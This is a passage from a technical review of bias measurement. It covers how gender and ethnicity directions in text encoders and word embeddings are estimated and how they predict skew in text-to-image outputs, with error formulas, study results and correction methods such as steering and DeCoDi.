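The proof also assumes that the model always draws what the prompt asks for, and that gender and occupation are statistically independent. But the theorem is meant to apply to pictures from neutral prompts, where gender and occupation are strongly linked. The researchers defend the independence assumption by pointing out that they generate equal numbers of pictures per group for the reference points. They also prove a version that allows a small dependence ε. In that version, if the frequencies are equal, the squared distances differ by at most about 4ρ²ε. They report that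 ε is below 0.01 in their training pictures, but this doesn't show that it is small in pictures from neutral prompts.

### An assistant in a pink hat

Real prompts usually contain more than an occupation. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat" on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compared the CLIP embedding of each word with the average embedding of 1,000 pictures of women or men. "Pink" was very similar to the average for women, while "hat" had a similarity of over 0.6 with the average for men.

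Their bias adherence score combines these similarities. For a main word m, such as "assistant", and a gender with average picture embedding p, each word c in the prompt gets a weight:

weight(c) = exp((cos(m, c) + cos(p, c)) / τ)

B = total weight of the context words / total weight of all the words, including m

score = the larger value of |0.5 − B| for the two genders

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A score of 0 means that the main word and its context contribute equally, which doesn't imply equal numbers of men and women. For example, "assistant" and "pink hat" could both lean female and still score close to 0.

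The researchers use the score as a starting estimate for their own correction, which updates the estimate as the picture forms. This left an average skew of 0.04, on a scale where 0 is an even split and values near 1 mean that almost everyone has the same gender. The skew was 0.16 without a starting estimate and rose to 0.19 with plain similarity as the estimate. This is not encouraging for detectors based on plain similarity, although it tests a correction rather than a prediction.

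Li, Chang and Chen also tested earlier corrections, including self-discovery, which adds a learned vector inside the image network. The table shows the skew first for prompts with only an occupation, then for prompts that add clothing or an accessory.

| Profession | No correction: plain / with context | Self-discovery: plain / with context |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.37 |
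| Mechanic | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.42 |
| Nurse | 0.97 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.94 |
| Secretary | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.76 |
| Average of all professions tested | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.61 |

Self-discovery worked very well when the prompt asked only for a mechanic, and much less well when context words added something for the mechanic to wear. Its average across professions barely changed with context words, because it already did poorly on plain prompts. The researchers describe context words as a major cause of failure, and the table supports this for some professions but not on average. Another method, FairQueue, kept the skew at 0.04 with context words, but its pictures often no longer showed the profession.

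Without correction, context reduced the skew for nurses and increased it for secretaries. Some effects would be hard to guess from the words alone. For example, green hats increased the skew for assistants and several other office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also found that words such as "pink" and "child" shift pictures toward women.

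Adding up the scores of individual words is unlikely to predict what the model generates. In one example, Li, Chang and Chen removed the "woman" component from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone, and the person's apparent gender didn't change. Removing it from every word of "an assistant" or every word of "a pink hat" produced a man, probably because the encoder spreads each word's meaning over its neighbours. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it. A score should therefore use the embedding of the whole prompt, and researchers should test it on prompts as long as the ones people write.

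### The same question for word embeddings

Several years earlier, researchers had a similar argument about whether bias scores for word embeddings predict bias in the systems that use them. An intrinsic measure, such as the association test WEAT, uses only the embeddings. A downstream (or extrinsic) measure is based on how a system that uses the embeddings treats different groups.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias scores for word embeddings with bias in the systems that use them. They made embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or moving the finished vectors. They then trained systems on the embeddings to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they found no correlation that held in all conditions. Pronoun systems built on word2vec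 showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built on fastText, which also uses parts of words, showed none. For English hate speech, one measure correlated positively when the researchers moved the vectors and negatively when they changed the text.

However, the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT word list is about mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test is about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), Katô and Miyao took the words for the intrinsic measure from the downstream test. They found moderate to high correlations with some downstream measures but little or none with the others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment on language models in which both measures had used the same dataset and correlated strongly. When the intrinsic measure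 used a different dataset, the correlation fell to r² = 0.025.

These results support scoring individual prompts more than the title of the 2020 paper suggests. A detector's score and the generator's output are at least based on the same prompt. But a score that predicts the output for occupations may not do so for hobbies or places.

Newer evidence on language models mostly suggests that association scores predict behavior poorly, but it is imprecise. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, the strength of a model's status associations correlated at only 0.20 with the effect of surnames on its decisions. The study covered only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Surnames also had almost no effect on decisions in most models, so there was little for the associations to predict.

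*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between intrinsic bias and downstream performance in CLIP encoders. More capable encoders therefore tend to have stronger social associations, but the correlations don't show that these associations predict unfair results.

### A common cause, and other influences

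Even a strong correlation between scores and pictures wouldn't show that one causes the other. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with US labour data for about 75 professions and found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in the workforce and the share in the pictures. Text encoders are trained on captions that describe the same world, so their gender scores probably correlate with the workforce data too. A score with a correlation of 0.75 with the labour data would have a correlation of about 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.65 with the pictures, even if the image network didn't use the gender lean in the embedding.

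Such a correlation would still be useful for flagging prompts, although in this example a table of labour statistics would work better. The correlation would give no reason to expect that changing the embedding would change the pictures.

Scores computed from finished pictures are imperfect too. *MineTheGap* (2025) compares generated pictures with a language model's variations of the prompt. Its ranking of professions correlated at 0.62 to 0.72 with the actual gender majority in each profession, depending on the encoder. A score computed without the pictures seems unlikely to do much better.

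A prompt's score also stays the same when other parts of the system change. Roos and colleagues found that changing only a trained model's sampling settings, such as the guidance strength and the amount of fresh noise, could reduce or increase the skew. *MineTheGap* found more bias at higher guidance in three versions of Stable Diffusion. This fits the earlier finding that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 draw surgeons very differently even though they share two text encoders. A score might rank prompts correctly for one model at fixed settings, but the threshold for "skewed" would need recalibrating after any change.

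Commercial systems add another complication because they may rewrite the prompt. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E produced more women than men in most of their tests, and saw that OpenAI had changed their prompts internally. A score for the user's original prompt would then describe different text from what the model received.

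### Moving the vector and measuring the effect

A causal test changes the direction's component in a model and measures what happens to the output. Hannah Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans do this for language models in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. "White-box" means that the auditor can see and change the model's internal activations. For gender and lending, the audit works as follows:

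1. Compute a gender vector v from sentences that contain gendered language, giving more weight to those the model itself associates strongly with one gender.
2. Write 1,000 loan applications that don't mention gender.
3. Remove each application's existing component along v, so that all of them start from a neutral point.
4. Add λv, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.
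5. Record the probability that the model calls the applicant a bad credit risk, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

The researchers compared this with two ordinary tests, which change only the text. One states the applicant's gender, and the other adds a first name that belongs almost exclusively to women or to men. The table shows differences in percentage points, and negative numbers mean that the model predicts bad credit less often for women than for men.

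| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender suggested almost no bias, while names and steering both revealed some. The results with names show that ordinary text can produce an effect similar to steering. The sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable, however, because the slope is the change for one unit of λ, and going from fully masculine to fully feminine would change the result by about twice as much.

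The audit also found very little bias in most models on university admissions and medical questions. Steering barely changed how much the lending decisions depended on other factors, such as credit history.

The results for race are harder to interpret. Steering Saul-7B, a legal model, toward the Black end of the race vector raised its conviction rate by about 20 points per unit of λ. A race vector from different texts raised it by only 5 points per unit, possibly because that vector came from another layer. But stating that the defendant was Black, rather than white, lowered the rate by 15 points. Perhaps the model responds differently to explicit mentions of race than to subtler cues.

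The audit also helps explain why an association score can fail to predict the output. For small changes, the effect is roughly

change in output = sensitivity × displacement along the direction

The score measures only the displacement. If two prompts both have a displacement of 0.3, the output changes by 12 points for a prompt with a sensitivity of 40 points per unit, and by 1.5 points for a prompt with a sensitivity of 5. The score can rank prompts well only if their sensitivities are similar.

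Researchers have run parts of this test on image models. Sambandham and Schön added increasing amounts of a gender vector and found a steady change in apparent gender. This shows that the model responds to the vector, but it might do so even if the original skew came entirely from the image network. Chen and colleagues traced which layers matter by using pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated gender or race. Because those prompts state the attribute, the results don't explain why a neutral prompt mostly produces images of men.

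Removing group information from a neutral prompt is a more informative test. *FairImagen* (2025) does this by projecting CLIP-based prompt embeddings into a space that contains as little group information as possible. This reduced the skew but moderately worsened picture quality and fit to the prompt. Together with LightFair's results, this is good evidence that the prompt's embedding causes part of the skew. A full test would also check whether the prompts with the highest scores improve the most.

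### Errors in counting men and women

All these comparisons require counting the men and women in the pictures, usually with an attribute classifier. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three such classifiers on generated faces. DeepFace and FairFace classified at least 98.5% of male faces correctly. Accuracy on female faces varied much more. The third, InsightFace, classified only 1% of "unhappy" Black women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 as women.

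Unequal errors can create a skew where none exists. If p is the true share of men, and the classifier's accuracy is a on men and b on women, then

measured share of men = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

With a = 99% and b = 80%, an evenly split set appears to contain 59.5% men. If a and b are known, one can solve for the true share:

p = (measured share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Gupta and Brown argue that such errors can't explain their main finding, a measured share of 76.4% men. If the true share were 50%, the classifier would have to mislabel more than half of the women, which seems unlikely for DeepFace, the classifier they used. But their hand check of 50 pictures is compatible with an overall accuracy from about 87% to 99%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about shifts in gender, age and race across eight image models. It reports no evidence that classifier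 accuracy varied enough with the depicted emotion to explain those shifts.

Other checks have been more reassuring. Sambandham and Schön tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that stated each person's gender and race. The classifiers agreed closely, with a score of 0.94 for gender, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, faces from explicit prompts may be easier to classify than faces from neutral ones, and classifiers that agree can still make the same mistakes.

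The score and the count are especially likely to share mistakes when CLIP provides both. Li, Chang and Chen labelled gender with the same version of CLIP that supplies Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder. If CLIP associates scrubs with women, it may place the word "nurse" closer to "woman" and also label a man in scrubs as a woman. The score would then appear to predict the pictures better than it does. LightFair avoided this problem by using separate gender and race classifiers for the count.

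## How much the result depends on the chosen examples

A different set of example words would give a different attribute direction, and so a different score for every prompt. Averaging over enough word pairs removes the random part of this variation, but not the part that comes from errors the pairs share.

### How many pairs are enough

The effect of random error follows from a simple model of the difference dᵢ between the two embeddings in pair i:

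dᵢ = m g + εᵢ

Here g is the true attribute direction, with length one, and m is the distance between the groups along it. The noise εᵢ has typical length s and is independent across pairs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to g.

Averaging n pairs leaves m g as it is and shrinks the noise to a length of about s/√n. The average is then the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are m and s/√n. Its cosine with the true direction is about:

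cos = m / √(m² + s²/n) = 1 / √(1 + s²/(n m²))

If the noise is twice as long as the true difference (s = 2m), one pair gives a cosine of 0.45 (an error of 63 degrees), ten pairs give 0.85 (32 degrees) and 40 pairs give 0.95 (18 degrees).

We can't observe s and m directly, but we can estimate their ratio from the cosine between two pair differences, which in this model is about m² / (m² + s²). Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found that this cosine averaged 0.5 for ten gender pairs in word2vec, which implies s = m. Ten pairs would then give a direction whose cosine with the true direction is 0.95. That is probably too high, because their list includes "she" and "he", "her" and "his", and "herself" and "himself", whose noise is unlikely to be independent.

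The noise can be much larger in language models. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares single differences with their average for 36 behaviors of the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat. For the behaviors that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average, so s is about 1.7m. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, so s is at least 3.9m. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 would take 28 pairs in the easy case and about 140 in the hard case. With ten pairs, the cosine in the hard case would be only 0.63.

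In the thesis, vectors computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviors, and vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. These measurements fit the formula well.

### Error that every pair shares

Now suppose that every difference also contains the same unwanted vector b:

dᵢ = m g + b + εᵢ

If b is half as long as m g and at a right angle to it, the cosine cannot exceed 1 / √(1 + 0.25), or 0.89, however many pairs there are. The table uses the same noise as before, s = 2m.

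| Pairs | Cosine with random error only | Cosine with shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The random and shared errors are equally large at 16 pairs. Beyond that point, adding a different kind of example helps more than adding more of the same kind.

Prompt wording can produce large errors that all the examples share. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven prompt templates for each behavior. With 200 to 500 examples, two vectors from the same template had a cosine above 0.99, so little random error remained. Yet vectors from different templates had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. One likely reason is that some templates included the answer and others stopped just before it, so the program recorded activations at different stages of the model's task.

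All seven templates steered the model about equally well on average, so a vector can evidently contain a lot of unrelated material and still steer in the right direction. Unrelated material is more likely to distort a similarity score. The score is a dot product, w · (m g + b), so it includes the prompt's similarity to the template component b as well as to the gender direction g. A prompt could therefore score high on "gender" only because it resembles the template.

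### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of pair affects scores. They took ten gender pairs and 320 professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues and scored every profession with each pair. They then used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the ten sets of scores agreed on which professions lean male and which lean female. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

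| Measure | Agreement between pairs | Professions with the same lean for all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in cosines, as in WEAT | 0.45 | About a quarter |
| RIPA, a projection | 0.42 | About a quarter |
| Lean of the 100 nearest neutral words | 0.29 | Under 15% |

"Surgeon" leaned male on RIPA when the example pair was "she" and "he", but female when it was "woman" and "man". Switching from one pair to another changed a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in about two-thirds of cases, with the standard deviation measured over some 48,000 common words.

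Geometry explains much of this. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so a word vector pointing in a random direction has a one in three chance (60/180) of falling on the female side of one and the male side of the other. That would give a kappa of about 0.33. Agreement was slightly higher for the real professions on the two projection-based measures, presumably because some of them lean strongly toward one gender.

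Even pairs that look interchangeable can give different results. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen" as examples of pairs with roughly the same difference, but switching from one pair to the other changed the sign of RIPA for 91 of the 320 professions.

The result is less damaging for methods that average many pairs. If s = m and the noise is independent, directions from two separate sets of ten pairs would be about 25 degrees apart. Only 14% of random words would change sign, and most of those would have scores near zero. The test also treats zero as the neutral point, although a direction alone doesn't determine one. Some of the sign changes may therefore come from a shift that affects all professions equally. Comparing how each pair ranks the professions would have avoided this problem.

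Other results in the same study are harder to dismiss. Capitalized pairs, such as "She" and "He", had an average agreement of only 0.39 to 0.43 with their lowercase versions. Agreement was as low as 0.03 for "gal" and "guy", perhaps because "Guy" is also a first name. With "she" and "he" as the pair, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

The researchers also tested words with a clear gender, such as "hen" and "rooster". Average agreement with the true gender was only 0.42, even on the best measure. For stereotyped traits such as "assertive" and "compassionate", average agreement was below 0.2 on every measure. No pair of example words was best at everything. "Woman" and "man" did fairly well on animals with the cosine measure but were close to chance on traits, where "mother" and "father" did best.

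Zhang and colleagues also question the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. An analogy program starts at "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are similar, with a cosine of 0.77, so the answer tends to be a close neighbour of the starting word. "Homemaker" is such a neighbour, with a cosine of 0.50 to "computer programmer", compared with an average of 0.13 for random word pairs. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" also turns "apple" into "apples", and it gave the right plural for 76% of the nouns in a standard test. Plurals have nothing to do with gender, so a striking analogy is poor evidence that a direction represents gender.

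### Where the example words come from

Researchers rarely choose example words at random, so their choices can introduce shared errors. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and looked up where the words came from. Many papers used more than one source:

| Source of the words | Papers |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the texts under study | 7 |
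| Earlier papers on bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Official population data | 2 |

Reusing the same example words makes results easier to compare, but it also carries the same errors from study to study. If several papers find the same bias with the same ten word pairs, they haven't confirmed it independently.

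Some sets contain the stereotypes that researchers wanted to measure. A set for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it would link women to housework even if the rest of the text didn't. A set for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds in judgements about weight and age. A set of unpleasant words includes "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which some texts may associate more often with certain groups.

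Antoniak and Mimno measure how well a direction separates the two sets of words that define it. They rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the direction and find the difference between the two sets' average ranks. They rescale this difference to run from 0 to 1 and call it coherence. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, if the female words had an average rank of 500 and the male words 9,500, the difference would be 9,000 places, or about 0.9 of the full range.

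In embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles, a set of family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another gender set, with rarer words such as "countrywoman" and "sororal", scored only 0.375. Lists of names for Black and white Americans scored 0.050, so the direction barely separated them. Those lists contain common surnames from population data, and both include "Harris" and "Robinson". This is a strong reason to be cautious about using surnames, but it may not apply to the first names that Dev and Phillips used for their ethnicity directions.

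The choice of set can also change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno compared each of six sets of female words with unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. The six sets gave similar results for reviews of romances but very different results for reviews of history and biography. Depending on the set, a researcher would find either a large difference between the genres or no clear difference. One set consisted of occupations and social roles such as "nanny" and "socialite", so it may have measured attitudes to those roles more than to women.

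van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with newly written code, because the original code was not public. They reproduced most of the results, including the low coherence of name lists and the wide variation between sets of female words. The original paper also reported that two sets with similar average embeddings gave a weaker principal component, but showed this only for Wikipedia articles. They found the same pattern in *New York Times* articles, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed.

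Both studies, like Zhang and colleagues' study, used older word embeddings, so their figures don't carry over to CLIP. In the closest test on recent image generators, Sambandham and Schön varied the number of source professions but kept the attribute words the same, so their results give little evidence about the choice between "female", "woman" and "she". Running the ten-pair test on CLIP would take very little computing time.

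### What predicts failure in language models

Researchers have studied the reliability of directions more closely in language models, though mostly for behaviors and personality traits, not demographic attributes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested each vector on 500 new multiple-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases overall, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

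Two properties of the examples predicted how well a vector worked. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean, which is high when the pairs agree. The other is how far apart the two groups lie along the direction, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean of group A − mean of group B| / √(½ (variance of A + variance of B))

Suppose the two groups' averages are 4 units apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ drops to 1, the groups overlap heavily, and adding the same vector to every example moves many of them too far or not far enough.

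Changing the template did little to help with the behaviors that were hard to steer. The thesis concludes that the model probably doesn't represent those behaviors along one straight line, in which case better examples wouldn't help much.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested 38 datasets on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

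SNR = (length of the mean difference)² / (total variance of group A + total variance of group B)

The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and steering success was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. In artificial data with a known true direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

The formula for random error explains why. If the examples in the two groups are independent, the SNR is roughly m²/s², so the cosine is about 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR)). An SNR of 0.25 corresponds to s = 2m. But the noise in the artificial data was random for each example. An error shared across examples would lengthen the mean difference and raise the SNR, so a high SNR doesn't rule out a shared error.

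Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these results. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, personas and writing styles, and had GPT-4.1 rate the resulting text. The separation between positive and negative examples barely correlated with the ratings (−0.045). They also found that more examples allowed stronger steering, even though the separation shrank.

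The simple model can account for both findings. The average of n differences has a length of about √(m² + s²/n), where s²/n is the contribution of the remaining noise. For s = 2m, the length falls from 2.2m with one pair to 1.05m with 40, while the direction becomes more accurate. A vector may therefore be long only because it is noisy, so it is necessary to divide by the spread, as the SNR does. The studies also measured success differently, since Bhattarai and Alhanai used the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Bas and Novak define separation ambiguously, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between trait ratings.

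### Words with several meanings

"Black" and "white" refer to colors as well as people, and averaging can't remove this ambiguity if every pair contains the same two words. In an older embedding, the vector for "black" is roughly a weighted average of its meanings. Suppose a third of each word's uses refer to color. If the contrast between the colors is as large as the contrast between the groups of people and at a right angle to it, the error shared by all the pairs is half as long as the true difference, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions can't exceed 0.89.

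In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched web text for mentions of demographic groups using 97 keywords, such as "Asian", "blind" and "Christian". Some of the matches weren't about these groups. For example, "Asian" matches "Asian cuisine" as well as "Asian visitors". Other false matches include female fireflies, poor reviews and a photographer whose first name is Christian.

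To filter these out, they wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". They had a large language model judge whether each sentence used the keyword in that sense, then trained a smaller model on its answers. The two models agreed moderately, with an average kappa of about 0.59. Agreement wasn't much higher when people labeled sentences for a small set of keywords, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70 among the annotators and between them and the models. Some cases are unclear to anyone, such as "the Asian market", which could mean people or a place, unlike "Asian consumers".

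The filter also can't remove every unwanted association. "Collar" was still among the words most typical of sentences about white people, presumably because of "white-collar".

Modern encoders read words in context, so "a photo of a Black doctor" is much less ambiguous than "black" alone. Researchers should therefore compute ethnicity directions from full phrases about people. They can also mix terms whose other meanings differ, such as "Black" and "African American". Averaging can then reduce part of the error from the unwanted meanings, because those meanings vary between examples. The terms aren't synonyms, though, since many Black people are not American.

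### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine. A pair such as "actor" and "actriz" therefore differs in grammatical gender as well as in the gender of the person, and a direction computed from such pairs contains both differences. The grammatical part is an error shared by every pair.

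Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate the two. They collected almost 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language. They subtracted the average embedding of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones to get a direction for grammatical gender that should have little to do with people, then removed this direction from all words.

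On average over four language encoders, this eliminated 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns. It kept 82% of the gap between 100 pairs of occupation words, such as "profesor" and "profesora". That is a good result, and the plain average did better overall than two directions learned by classifiers. (One of the printed formulas measures the remaining gap along the direction that has just been removed, where it must be zero. The reported scores make sense only if the researchers measured the gap along a separate direction for social gender, as another passage suggests.)

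The researchers also compared simple templates with natural sentences from Wikipedia and concluded that templates give the purest direction. Their figures support this only weakly. Templates removed more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and encoder, but by less than two percentage points. On the combined score, which also counts how well the occupation gap is preserved, templates and unweighted natural sentences each scored best in three of the six combinations.

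Masculine and feminine forms of a noun can still differ in meaning after grammatical gender is removed, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out that such a difference can be a form of bias. In Spanish, "secretario" can be the title of a senior official, while "secretaria" more often suggests an office assistant. A direction computed from examples that include this pair would partly represent status. Neutral prompts are also harder to write in languages with grammatical gender, because the ordinary word for an occupation is often masculine by default. A direction that works in English therefore needs new examples and tests in Spanish, not just a translated word list.

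### Checks before using a direction

A practitioner can begin by computing the direction without some of the pairs, then checking whether it places the female word above the male word in each omitted pair. A random direction would sort ten unrelated pairs correctly only about once in 1,000 attempts. Comparing words within a pair also avoids the need to locate the neutral point. The omitted words should be of a different kind from the others. If the direction comes from pronouns, "actress" and "actor" are a better test than "herself" and "himself".

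Resampling estimates the random error. The practitioner splits the pairs at random into two halves, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine r between them. After averaging r over many splits, the expected cosine between the full direction and the one that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give is:

reliability = √(2r / (1 + r))

For r = 0.6, this is 0.87. Resampling can also show which scores are safe to use. If the score for "surgeon" changes sign in a third of the random selections of pairs, the system shouldn't treat the word as leaning either way.

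Shuffling tests whether the word pairs share a direction. With PCA, the practitioner can re-pair the words at random, for example "mother" with "brother", and check whether the first component still dominates. When Antoniak and Mimno did this with gender pairs, the dominant component disappeared. With social class pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component explained more of the variance after shuffling than before, which suggests that the original pairing captured little.

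Re-pairing doesn't change a plain average of differences, so that method needs another version of the test. The practitioner swaps the words in randomly chosen pairs, so that some differences point from male to female and others the opposite way. The true difference then mostly cancels out. With ten pairs and s = 2m, the average's length typically falls from 1.18m to 0.71m. Ten pairs allow 512 distinct patterns of swaps, so if the original order gives the longest average, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 512. Four pairs allow only eight patterns, which is too few for a convincing result.

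Held-out words of the same kind, resampling and shuffling can all miss an error shared by every example pair. Finding it requires a second, independently chosen set, such as first names to check a direction from gendered words. Random error in both sets lowers the cosine between their directions, and dividing that cosine by the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. If the cosine is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.87, the corrected value is 0.79. If each set's shared error is about the same size as the other's and unrelated to it, the square root of the corrected value, 0.89, estimates the cosine each set's direction would have with the true direction given unlimited examples.

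That estimate is too high if both sets have the same flaw, as two lists of American names might. It also helps to run the whole system with each set and count how many prompts it treats differently, because the size of the angle between the directions may not indicate how many decisions change.

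## Directions that carry more than one attribute

Moving along one attribute's direction can also change another attribute, which is called entanglement. For example, a gender direction can also change people's age or ethnicity, even if it has no random error. Entanglement can come from the model, which may have learned in training to associate the attributes, or from example words that happen to combine them. Better example words only help with the second cause.

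Suppose a gender direction (from woman to man) and an age direction (from young to old) both have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.3. Adding two units of the gender direction also raises the age score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the men will tend to look older than the women they replace. Sambandham and Schön, whose vectors for different groups overlap in this way, call the overlap itself entanglement, but it matters to a user only if it changes the pictures.

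Entanglement also affects things other than people. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two earlier correction methods change both the apparent race of a "successful man with his house" and the house itself. If the new houses were consistently smaller, the correction would replace a demographic skew with a stereotype about wealth.

### Young women and old men

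Yiğit Ekin and Yossi Gandelsman report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* that when a language model's example pairs for age contrasted young women with old men, the resulting direction changed gender as well as age.

If the effects of age and gender on the embedding simply add up, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of men among the old examples and q the share among the young ones. The average difference is then:

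age vector = (old − young) + (p − q) × (man − woman)

Let p be the share of men among the old examples and q the share among the young. The vector then contains a fraction p − q of the gender difference. If all the old examples are men and all the young ones are women, p − q is 1 and the vector contains the whole difference. If 80% of the old and 60% of the young are men, it contains a fifth. The error disappears when p = q, even if both are 80%, so the two lists need the same proportion of men, but that proportion doesn't have to be half.

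Ekin and Gandelsman reduce this mixing of attributes in two ways. First, they ask GPT-4.1-mini for 100 pairs of sentences in which only the words for the concept differ. They tell it to use neutral words such as "person" and not to mention age, gender or ethnicity unless that is the target. Second, their system averages only the embeddings of the relevant tokens, which for age are "young" and "old". For each new prompt, a smaller language model picks the tokens to steer, such as "man" when adding a smile to "a portrait of a man".

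Steering fewer tokens limits unwanted changes. On FLUX.1-dev, steering every token changed the pictures by 0.34 on a measure of visual distance from the originals, while steering only the selected tokens changed them by 0.20. The edit was almost as strong (0.38 against 0.44 on the paper's measure of success). But these are averages over many kinds of edits, including smiles, rust and cartoon styles. The evidence that balanced pairs separate age from gender is a set of example pictures, and the main tests don't measure how often an age edit changes someone's gender.

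Neither step can remove an association the model has already learned. If the encoder represents "old person" as more male than "young person", even neutral pairs will produce a direction with some gender in it. Leaving out the other tokens doesn't fully remove their influence either, because in an encoder such as T5, each word's embedding also reflects the words around it. The quality of the pairs also depends on the language model, and smaller models wrote more repetitive examples, which weakened the benefit. Steering also requires a generator that can draw both ends of the range. The researchers couldn't steer from five fingers to six because the generator drew five even when prompted for six.

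A possible fix for a learned correlation is to subtract from the gender direction its projection on the age direction, which makes the two perpendicular. In the earlier example, this removes the unwanted 0.6 from the age score. The picture's age may still change, because a generator can respond to age along other directions too. Ekin and Gandelsman found a cosine of only 0.03 between their vector for smiling and one from another method, SAEdit. If two nearly perpendicular vectors can both add a smile, a gender vector that is perpendicular to one age vector may still affect age.

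### DeCoDi and its word lists

The clearest measurements of side effects come from DeCoDi, the method in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*. DeCoDi pushes each picture away from a list of words describing the overrepresented group. The researchers had GPT-4o write the lists:

- For nurses, the list describes women, with words such as "feminine", "makeup", "slender build" and "young female".
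- For firefighters, it describes white people, with words such as "pale skin", "blonde" and "narrow nose".
- For chief executives, it describes old people, with words such as "wrinkles" and "gray hair", but also "middle-aged".

The method adds one term to the usual guidance formula. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise without a prompt (U), with the user's prompt (P) and with the word list as a prompt (B). The system combines them as follows:

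guided prediction = U + 7.5 × (P − U − γ)

γ = s × (B − U) + 0.5 × v

The difference B − U is a direction toward the listed traits, recomputed at every step, and s sets how strongly the correction pushes away from it. The term v is a running average of γ that carries over some of the push from earlier steps. The correction starts only after a warm-up period, so that the picture's basic layout can form first.

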